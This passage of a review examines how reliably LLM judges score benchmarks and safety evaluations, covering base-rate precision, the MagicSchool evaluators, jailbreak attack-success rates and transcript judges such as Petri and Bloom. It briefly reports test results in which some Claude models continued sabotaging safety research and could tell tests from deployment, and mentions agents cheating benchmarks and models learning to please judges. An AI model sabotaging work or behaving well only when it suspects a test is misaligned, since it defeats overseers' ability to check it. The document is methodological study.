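The rubric can also cause scoring errors. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) looked at HealthBench Professional criteria that bundle several requirements into one. An answer that meets only one half of a criterion gets full credit if the criterion is "either A or B" but none if it is "both A and B". Splitting all the bundled criteria lowered the scores of six models by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 with another. The models' ranking stayed the same with both graders.

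Splitting isn't always an improvement, since a doctor may have written "either A or B" because one of them is enough. The judge cannot determine which reading the doctor intended, and a difference of a few points could decide whether a model clears a fixed pass mark.

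## Using judges in safety evaluation

In a safety evaluation, the judge often has to detect something rare, such as a reply that gives dangerous help. Missing a harmful reply may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, whereas a false alarm means that somebody has to read a harmless reply. The replies may also differ greatly from those used to validate the judge, because safety testers deliberately push models into unusual behaviour.

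### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them are harmful. An LLM judge catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and is right about 95% of the harmful replies and 95% of the harmless ones. It flags 590 replies, or 5.9%, as harmful, which is nearly six times the true rate. Only 95 of those flags are correct, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about one in six. Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If half of the replies were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, so precision measured on a balanced validation set does not show how precise the judge will be when harm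 is rare.

A judge like this also makes progress hard to see. If the developer cuts the harmful share from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls from 5.9% to 5.5%. Correcting for the judge's error rates can recover the true figure, but only if those rates are known very precisely. If researchers think the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies when it really flags 5%, the corrected rate before the improvement is 2.1% instead of 1%.

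Catching more of the harmful replies would barely improve the judge's precision, which would be only 17% even if it caught all 100. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to 66%. Whether one in six is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If people review every flag, they read about six replies for each harmful one they find, which is worthwhile if missing a harmful reply is worse than reviewing six replies. If nobody reviews the flags and a report gives the 5.9% flag rate as the rate of harmful replies, the figure is badly misleading.

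### The MagicSchool deployment

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the company's system of LLM judges, which MagicSchool calls evaluators. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, excessive praise or a reply that stops mid-sentence. The flags go to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates live conversations.

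Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million results, or 5.6%. A second model checked every flag and failed to corroborate 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to establish that the replies themselves hadn't got worse.

The team changed 21 evaluators in up to three ways. It picked a judge model for each one, rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted, and had 16 of the evaluators judge each reply three to five times, flagging it only if every run failed it. This last rule removes more random false alarms than a majority vote would, but it also misses real failures. If a judge fails a harmless reply in 30% of runs, the reply will fail all three runs only 2.7% of the time. But a real failure that the judge detects in 80% of runs would be flagged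 after three runs only 51% of the time.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The rise in confirmed failures suggests that the old evaluators missed real failures even though they raised 45 times as many flags. But part of the rise may come from a difference in checking, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags and read all of the new flags by hand. The team also tuned the new evaluators on these same cases, so their precision could be lower on other cases.

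The share of correct flags differs widely between evaluators. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were truncated or malformed replies, and the two evaluators that look for those made no false alarms. For the other 19 evaluators together, only 13 of 58 flags (22%) were right. That is still a great improvement, but the overall 49% is a poor guide to how often a flag for student safety is right.

### What planted failures can show

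An evaluator can avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. To guard against this, the team assembled 570 synthetic replies with unmistakable failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. The new versions caught all of them, while the old versions had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the evaluator.

This shows that the evaluators still catch blatant failures under the softer rubrics, but it doesn't show what share of real failures they miss. The team kept only blatant failures in the planted set and dropped borderline ones. If one real failure in ten is that blatant, an evaluator that catches all of those and half of the others catches 55% overall, yet it scores 100% on the planted set. The perfect score is also partly a result of selection, because the team deployed an evaluator in its most critical category only if it caught every planted case. For the smallest sets, 12 out of 12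 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues call the result a check on severe cases, not an estimate of how many failures the system finds.

To estimate misses, somebody has to read outputs that the judge did not flag, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises. In the example with 10,000 replies, only five of the 9,410 unflagged replies are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. But finding none in 300 only rules out a harmful share above about 1% of the unflagged replies, or 94 misses. The judge could still have caught as few as half of the harmful replies.

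Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader search first and reading what it finds. For example, someone looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could first collect every transcript in which the agent used the internet. The broader search has to catch nearly every relevant case, but many false alarms are acceptable.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates that a usable estimate of a judge's catch rate requires about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, people have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain the problem, or about 10,000 if 1% do.

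### Replies unlike those in the validation set

A judge's error rates can change when the replies change, even if the harm in them stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A fresh round of human labelling matched the original labels on at least 99% of the rewritten replies. They then ran four openly available safety judges on each version. Bullet points made little difference, but stories did:

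| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges missed more harmful stories but also raised fewer false alarms, so the change is partly due to their flagging stories less readily. Llama Guard 3 did the opposite. Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise is 12 replies and WildGuard's 10-point rise is only five. Still, a model that answers in a literary style could look safer than an equally harmful one that answers in lists.

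Replies from adversarial testing differ much more from ordinary ones. In these tests, researchers use automated methods to try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests on which they succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) audited the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded.

They used 100 requests from HarmBench, four open-weight models and five ways of submitting the requests. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its information was wrong. Only 1,437 of the replies were harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

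Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges, mainly on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. They report the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model being tested. On replies to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, this classifier had been right on 83% of the original replies and Llama Guard 3 on 92%.

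The comparison between the two studies isn't quite fair, because a judge had already flagged every reply in the newer one. Its harmless replies are mostly ones that look harmful, and it lacks the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Suppose the first judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies, and a second judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest. The second judge would be right on about 95% overall. The paper's claim that judges in adversarial testing are little better than a coin flip is therefore too broad. But the attack success rate is calculated from flagged replies, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal.

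A judge's false alarms matter most when an attack method makes many attempts. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply to a request, so the chance of a false success rises with each attempt. One method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags an average of one harmless reply in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of reporting a success against a model that never complied.

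Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's false positives by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. A researcher who trusted the raw figures would have misjudged which methods threaten the model most, and might have thought the model much less robust than it was.

This correction is rough. If the judge flags several replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the precision of a single flag. With a precision of 22% and five independent flags, it would be 71%. Flags on the same request are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower. The correction also can't add back harmful replies that the first judge missed, since nobody labelled those. The corrected rates are more useful as evidence that the raw rates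 are unreliable than as estimates of the true rates. The paper's advice to collect several flagged replies per request, instead of stopping at the first, seems sound.

Using more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time. Restricting a benchmark to these requests makes its scores more trustworthy but narrows what it measures, because requests that are hard to judge may involve subtler kinds of harm.

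### Errors that depend on the kind of harm

A single agreement figure can hide weak performance on the most serious harms. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering eight kinds of harmful behaviour, Cohen's kappa between the judge panel and human labels was above 0.88 for abusive content, discrimination and two other categories. It was 0.69 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 0.61 for sycophancy. These kappas aren't strictly comparable, because some harms may be more common in the labelled set than others. But a mistake about weapons is likely to do much more harm than one about abusive language, which is a reason to report agreement separately for each category.

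Some judges also refuse to rate certain transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models rated the behavior of the model running a safety test. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about weapons and cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. When only one judge gave a score, the study used that score. Recording refusals as "no problem found" instead could make the most dangerous categories look the safest, and dropping those transcripts could leave little data on those categories.

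The direction of a judge's errors also matters when researchers compare two models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often models gave harmful replies after different kinds of safety training. On 200 replies that two people had labelled, the judge disagreed with them on 14, and in 13 of those it rated a reply safe that they had called unsafe. A judge that errs this way understates harm, even with 93% agreement.

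The study argues that the improvement from its new method is, if anything, larger than reported, because the standard method left more harmful replies for the judge to miss. This depends on the judge having similar error rates for both methods, and those rates may differ if the new method mainly removes the obvious harmful replies. Thirteen misses across three models and three training conditions are too few to show whether they do.

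### Judges that read transcripts

Some safety evaluations test how a model behaves over a whole task, for example whether it deceives a user or sabotages its work. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model simulates a scenario, the tested model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for misconduct.

Anthropic researchers compared judge models with human raters for a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). They scored 40 transcripts by hand, from 1 to 10, for how strongly the tested model showed a given behaviour, and had 11 judge models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at these two models'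 mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

The 0.86 is good, but with 40 transcripts the interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts also cover 12 behaviours, and three or four for each is too few to tell whether the judge is good at detecting any particular one. The researchers picked transcripts from across the range of scores. In a real evaluation of a well-behaved model, nearly all the transcripts would have low scores, and the important question would be how many of the few high scores are right. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge and the human raters agreed most consistently at the two ends of the scale, which is encouraging because Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or more.

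A judge can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge with 50 human raters, and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84. When the study sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, agreement was 70%. The raters and the judge also marked the specific faults and good behaviours they saw in each transcript. The judge's F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours but only 0.11 for faults. F1 tends to be low when faults are rare, but the result is still a reason not to use the judge's list of faults to decide what to fix.

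Mohl and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, report catch rates and false-alarm rates separately. Their judges looked for benchmark flaws rather than misconduct, but in both tasks a few lines of a long transcript can decide the verdict. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts in which an agent could get the answer without doing the task, and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Sonnet caught only 17% of the transcripts with broken tools, perhaps because a transcript often doesn't show whether a failed command was part of the intended challenge. The human graders could see the judges' output as they worked, which may have inflated agreement.

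Long transcripts also cause practical problems. According to Dubois and colleagues, judges sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report content that isn't there. They recommend splitting long transcripts into parts, making the judge cite the lines it relies on, and revalidating the whole setup whenever the judge model changes.

### Whether the test would bring out the behaviour

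Even a perfect judge can only score what happened in the transcript. Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of the tasks in which it saw a good opportunity, but only two of 100 test scenarios offer one. A judge that scored every transcript correctly would most likely find no sabotage.

Gupta and colleagues show that a score can depend heavily on which model acts out the test scenarios. They changed only that model, keeping the scenarios fixed and Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. One of the tested models had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about six points higher for this trait than an ordinary model when most of the models ran the test, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A reader who saw only the GPT-5 result might have concluded that the trait was nearly absent, and validating the judge on more transcripts would not have revealed the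 mistake.

Making a safety test more realistic can weaken it in other respects. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for after its scenarios became more realistic. The transcripts suggested that opportunities for such actions had become less obvious and some models had missed them, so the lower scores were not evidence of better behaviour. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could plausibly produce the behaviour.

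In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. The judge flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but the institute reviewed them by hand and attributed the flags to judge errors. When sabotage is very rare or absent, nearly every flag is a false alarm. Reviewing the flags removes these false alarms, but it can't find sabotage that the judge missed.

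A second test gave the models a transcript in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The three models that continued it had no confirmed sabotage in the first test. The second situation is more artificial, and the institute treats it as less direct evidence about real use, but the difference in results came from the change of test, not from a better judge.

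The institute also found that all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment when asked to. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, an accurate judge will score its transcript as clean.

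## Whether judge reliability should be studied separately

A benchmark's designers can test their judge on answers to their own benchmark, or they can rely on studies that test judges in general, such as the comparison of 21 judges described earlier. Researchers disagree about how useful the general studies are. Some think one group can test a judge for everyone who uses it. Others think a judge's accuracy means little without knowing what it is scoring and how people will use the scores.

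### The case for separate study

Many benchmarks use the same few models as judges, so a fault in one model can distort every benchmark that uses it. It is wasteful for each team to discover that fault on its own, and some teams never look for one. Dev and colleagues note that evaluators rarely report a judge's reliability alongside their benchmark results.

Separate studies can also use questions with known answers. On an open-ended benchmark, researchers have to pay people to find the judge's mistakes. In the checklist experiment described earlier, Zhu knew which points each answer contained, and so could see that 25 of the judge's 85 errors were on five of the 130 checklist lines. A team that knows this can rewrite those lines instead of replacing the judge.

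Checking the scorer separately also helps to show whether a fault lies in the scorer or in the agent being tested. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task could look overconfident. Removing tasks with known grading errors improved almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures. The scorer here was an answer key, not an LLM judge, but a faulty judge could mislead people about an agent in the same way.

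Michael Kane, a scholar of educational testing, developed an account of validity that gives this separation a theoretical basis. In his argument-based approach, anyone who uses a test score has to spell out the inferences that lead from the answers to the conclusion, and then defend each one. For a chatbot that answers 500 medical questions, they might look like this:

| Inference | What it claims | What could undermine it |
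|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the 500 answers | The judge accepts wrong doses |
| Generalization | The chatbot would score about the same on other questions of this kind | The 500 questions are unusually easy |
| Extrapolation | The chatbot would also answer real patients well | Patients leave out symptoms that the test questions mention |
| Decision | A hospital should therefore use it | The remaining errors are too dangerous |

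Research on judges mainly supports the scoring inference. NIST AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A perfect judge would give the correct accuracy on the fixed benchmark, but the estimate for the larger population also depends on how the designers chose the questions.

Kane's account only partly supports separate study, because the scoring inference has two requirements. The judge has to apply the criteria accurately, which researchers can test on any set of answers with good labels. The criteria also have to suit the conclusion, which researchers can't establish by studying judges in general. For example, whether an answer should get a point for sending the patient to a specialist depends on what the hospital wants to know.

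### The precedent of machine translation

Machine translation researchers have tested their metrics separately since the late 2000s. At WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions, some teams submit translations and others submit metrics for scoring them. People rate the translations, and the organisers measure how closely each metric's scores match the ratings, for single sentences and for whole systems.

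This work showed that metrics based on neural networks matched human ratings better than BLEU did, and in 2022 the organisers advised researchers to stop using BLEU. It also exposed a problem with the human ratings. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors, and the resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' ratings. Some automatic metrics did better than the crowdworkers. A team that had only checked its metric against its own crowd ratings would probably have missed this.

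But translation research also shows the limits of general testing. In 2024, Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested translation metrics on biomedical texts and found that metrics trained on earlier human ratings lost much more of their accuracy than metrics without such training.

Translation is also unusually well suited to separate study, because a translation metric does much the same job every time, while an LLM judge's job changes with its prompt. Dev and colleagues treat the model, rubric and prompt template together as the judge. By that definition, two benchmarks that use GPT-5.4 with different rubrics have different judges, and a good reliability result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

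### The case against a general certificate

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory to argue that validity and reliability are properties of an interpretation of scores in a particular context, not of the test itself. They object that people often treat a judge as validated because an earlier study tested it, and then use it on a new task without rechecking it.

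Even on the same task, a judge's overall agreement with people may not predict how well it serves a particular purpose. Zhu cites a study in which overall agreement poorly predicted how well a judge would pick the best of several answers. One possible reason is that overall agreement includes many easy comparisons, whereas picking the best answer often means separating several good ones. Zhu also cites a case in which a judge passed a check on overall agreement, but claims about single aspects of quality failed.

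*Who judges the judges?* (2026) therefore tests judges of regulatory compliance on each criterion separately. Its test is weak, though, because it has 49 labelled cases for five criteria and scores judges by raw agreement on yes-or-no questions. A judge that marks everything as compliant would still get credit wherever "compliant" is the right answer.

The most detailed criticism comes from Chehbouni and colleagues in their 2025 paper, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, which challenges four common assumptions about LLM judges:

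- Judges can stand in for people. Studies usually support this by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but the ratings may be poor evidence themselves. A review of twenty years of human evaluation found that researchers often defined their criteria vaguely or not at all.
- Judges are capable evaluators. Some research found that judges followed their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confused criteria such as fluency and relevance. Judges also give plausible explanations, but the studies that the paper reviews did not test whether those explanations reflect how the judge reached its verdict.
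- Judges make evaluation scalable. Developers now use judges to produce training data and to guide training as well as to test the result. A model can then learn to please the judge without getting better at the task.
- Judges are cheap. The paper accepts that they generally cost less than people, but compares them to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website that researchers also welcomed as cheap and scalable. Data quality there later declined, and critics objected to the low pay. The paper argues that judges have hidden costs too, including their energy use and the income that crowdworkers may lose.

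These criticisms are only partly an argument against studying judge reliability separately. Research on judges can test whether they follow a definition or confuse two criteria, and much of the evidence against them comes from such research. But a study of a judge's accuracy wouldn't show what happens when developers train models against the judge, or who is harmed as a result.

Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that research on consistency is further along than research on validity. This is their impression from a qualitative review of frequently cited papers, not a count. The claim also depends on how one classifies the research. They list position bias under reliability, although the definition they adopt makes systematic error a problem of validity. Agreement with human ratings is also evidence about validity, and studies of judges routinely report it. Their claim is more convincing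 for less common checks, such as whether a fluency score reflects only fluency and whether a score predicts anything outside the test.

### When the decision sets the acceptable error

In safety evaluation, the objection is that no error rate is acceptable for every purpose. Suppose a strict judge misses 2% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while a lenient judge misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%. Their balanced accuracies are 94% and 94.5%, so they would score about equally in a general ranking.

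On 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, the strict judge catches eight more harmful replies but raises 891 more false alarms, about 111 for each extra catch. A team screening for replies that help with biological weapons would probably accept that ratio, but a team screening for mild rudeness would not.

This is a good argument against giving judges a single grade, but a weaker one against studying them separately, because researchers can publish both error rates and let each team weigh them. A harder problem is that the rates may change. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a finding by Eiras and colleagues that small changes to harmful replies could make a safety judge pass up to 100% of them. Another study found that adding an apology alone could mislead a judge. A team that relies on an error rate measured on ordinary replies is exposed to both problems.

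Evaluators in other high-stakes fields have similar concerns. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), on financial applications, argues that judges should serve the purpose of the validation and be used alongside fixed-rule checks and expert review. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that the highest-stakes decisions were about what to measure and why. A judge's reliability on other tasks could not have settled what to measure. Staff who read the raw data also found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

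### What the standards ask evaluators to report

The standards that evaluators can now follow show both approaches. The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, from *Reliability without Validity*, concentrates on the judge. It has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report the position-bias score.
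3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that the position-bias score is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps are specific and take little work, but a team could complete all five without looking at any answers from its own benchmark. The protocol also sets no minimum for kappa. Its position-bias limit is lenient because the score can stay low even when answer order changes many verdicts, as happened with GPT-4o-mini.

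*LLJ Cards* has 45 questions on five cards, starting with the intended use. The first card covers the field of application, its known risks and the audience for the evaluation. Later questions cover what the criteria miss, whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all, and what harm an incorrect result could do. Evaluators also have to give the model's version, the date they used it, the full prompt and how they calculated the final score. The paper recommends a pilot study on a random sample of cases plus some deliberately difficult ones.

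The cards' weakness is that they let the evaluator decide how to test the judge. Two of the questions are about whether the team has tested the judge for validity and reliability, but the cards don't specify which statistics to use or what result is good enough, so a team with 20 labels and a team with 2,000 could both answer yes.

Official guidance combines the two approaches but is less specific. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. It took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft begins with the purpose of the evaluation and ends with how to analyse and report the results. In its comment, Princeton University supported the draft's advice to qualify the claims in a report and asked for a warning that a single run doesn't establish reliable performance.

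In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a benchmark. They should then decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because automation can push them towards measuring things that a machine scores easily. If they use a judge, they should compare it with human judgements on a representative sample and keep its logs. The guidance doesn't specify a sample size or a required level of agreement. It also excludes much of safety evaluation, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave.

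*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting a whole evaluation, in which the judge is one item among many. The card lists the judge's model, prompt and configuration, and the independent checks of its reliability or bias. Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a judge, including the judge's error rates for each checklist item.

| Standard | What to report about the judge | What to report about the intended use |
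|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol | Chance-corrected agreement, position bias, repeatability, results on two benchmarks | Nothing |
| *LLJ Cards* | Version, prompt, scoring method, tests of validity and reliability | Field, audience, risks, limits of the criteria, harm from wrong results |
| International Network | Agreement with people on a representative sample, settings, logs | Purpose, and a definition of what the evaluation measures |
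| *Evaluation Cards* | Model, prompt, configuration, independent checks | Definition of correctness, evidence for the rubric |
| Zhu's four lines | False-accept and false-reject rates, overall and by checklist line | Nothing directly, but the size and variety of the test set |

A team could sensibly use the cards to decide what its judge has to do, then report Zhu's error rates on a random sample of answers from its own benchmark. The five-step protocol would be most useful earlier, to narrow down the candidates.

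### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides accept that judges need testing and that the purpose of an evaluation matters. They disagree about what a team may assume about a judge it hasn't tested on its own material. The answer depends largely on whether a judge's results on one set of tasks predict its results on another.

Ranking the judges in the 21-judge comparison by kappa on each benchmark provides a rough check. The rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.51 between MT-Bench and either of them. A judge's rank on one set of better and worse answers therefore seems to be a good guide to its rank on a similar set, while its rank on human preference votes is a poorer guide. The MT-Bench correlations are low partly because the judges' kappas on that benchmark are close together.

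Error rates carry over less well than rankings. GPT-4o ranks 18th on both JudgeBench and RewardBench, but it agrees with 67% of the labels on one and 88% on the other. Accuracy can even change within one benchmark, as it did between the two models' answers to Fiedler's biology questions. So far, general studies look more useful for choosing a judge than for correcting its scores.

A better test would measure many judges' error rates on many benchmarks with expert labels. Suppose a judge's false-accept rate averages a across benchmarks and varies between them with a standard deviation of d. A team that labels n bad answers from its own benchmark can estimate the local rate with a variance of a(1 − a)/n. Setting this equal to d² shows how many local labels the published average is worth:

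n = a(1 − a) / d²

If a is 20% and d is 2 percentage points, the published average is as informative as 400 labelled bad answers, and most teams could rely on it. If d is 15 points, it is only as informative as about seven, so a team would learn more by labelling ten bad answers of its own.

Separate study could still be valuable if d were large but predictable. For example, a judge's error rate might depend mainly on whether it can answer the benchmark's questions itself. General studies could then establish the rule, and each team would only need to measure how well the judge answers their benchmark's questions. The strongest evidence against separate study would be that misleading benchmark results usually come from badly chosen tasks or definitions. Better judges would then fix few of those results, even if every published error rate held exactly on other benchmarks.
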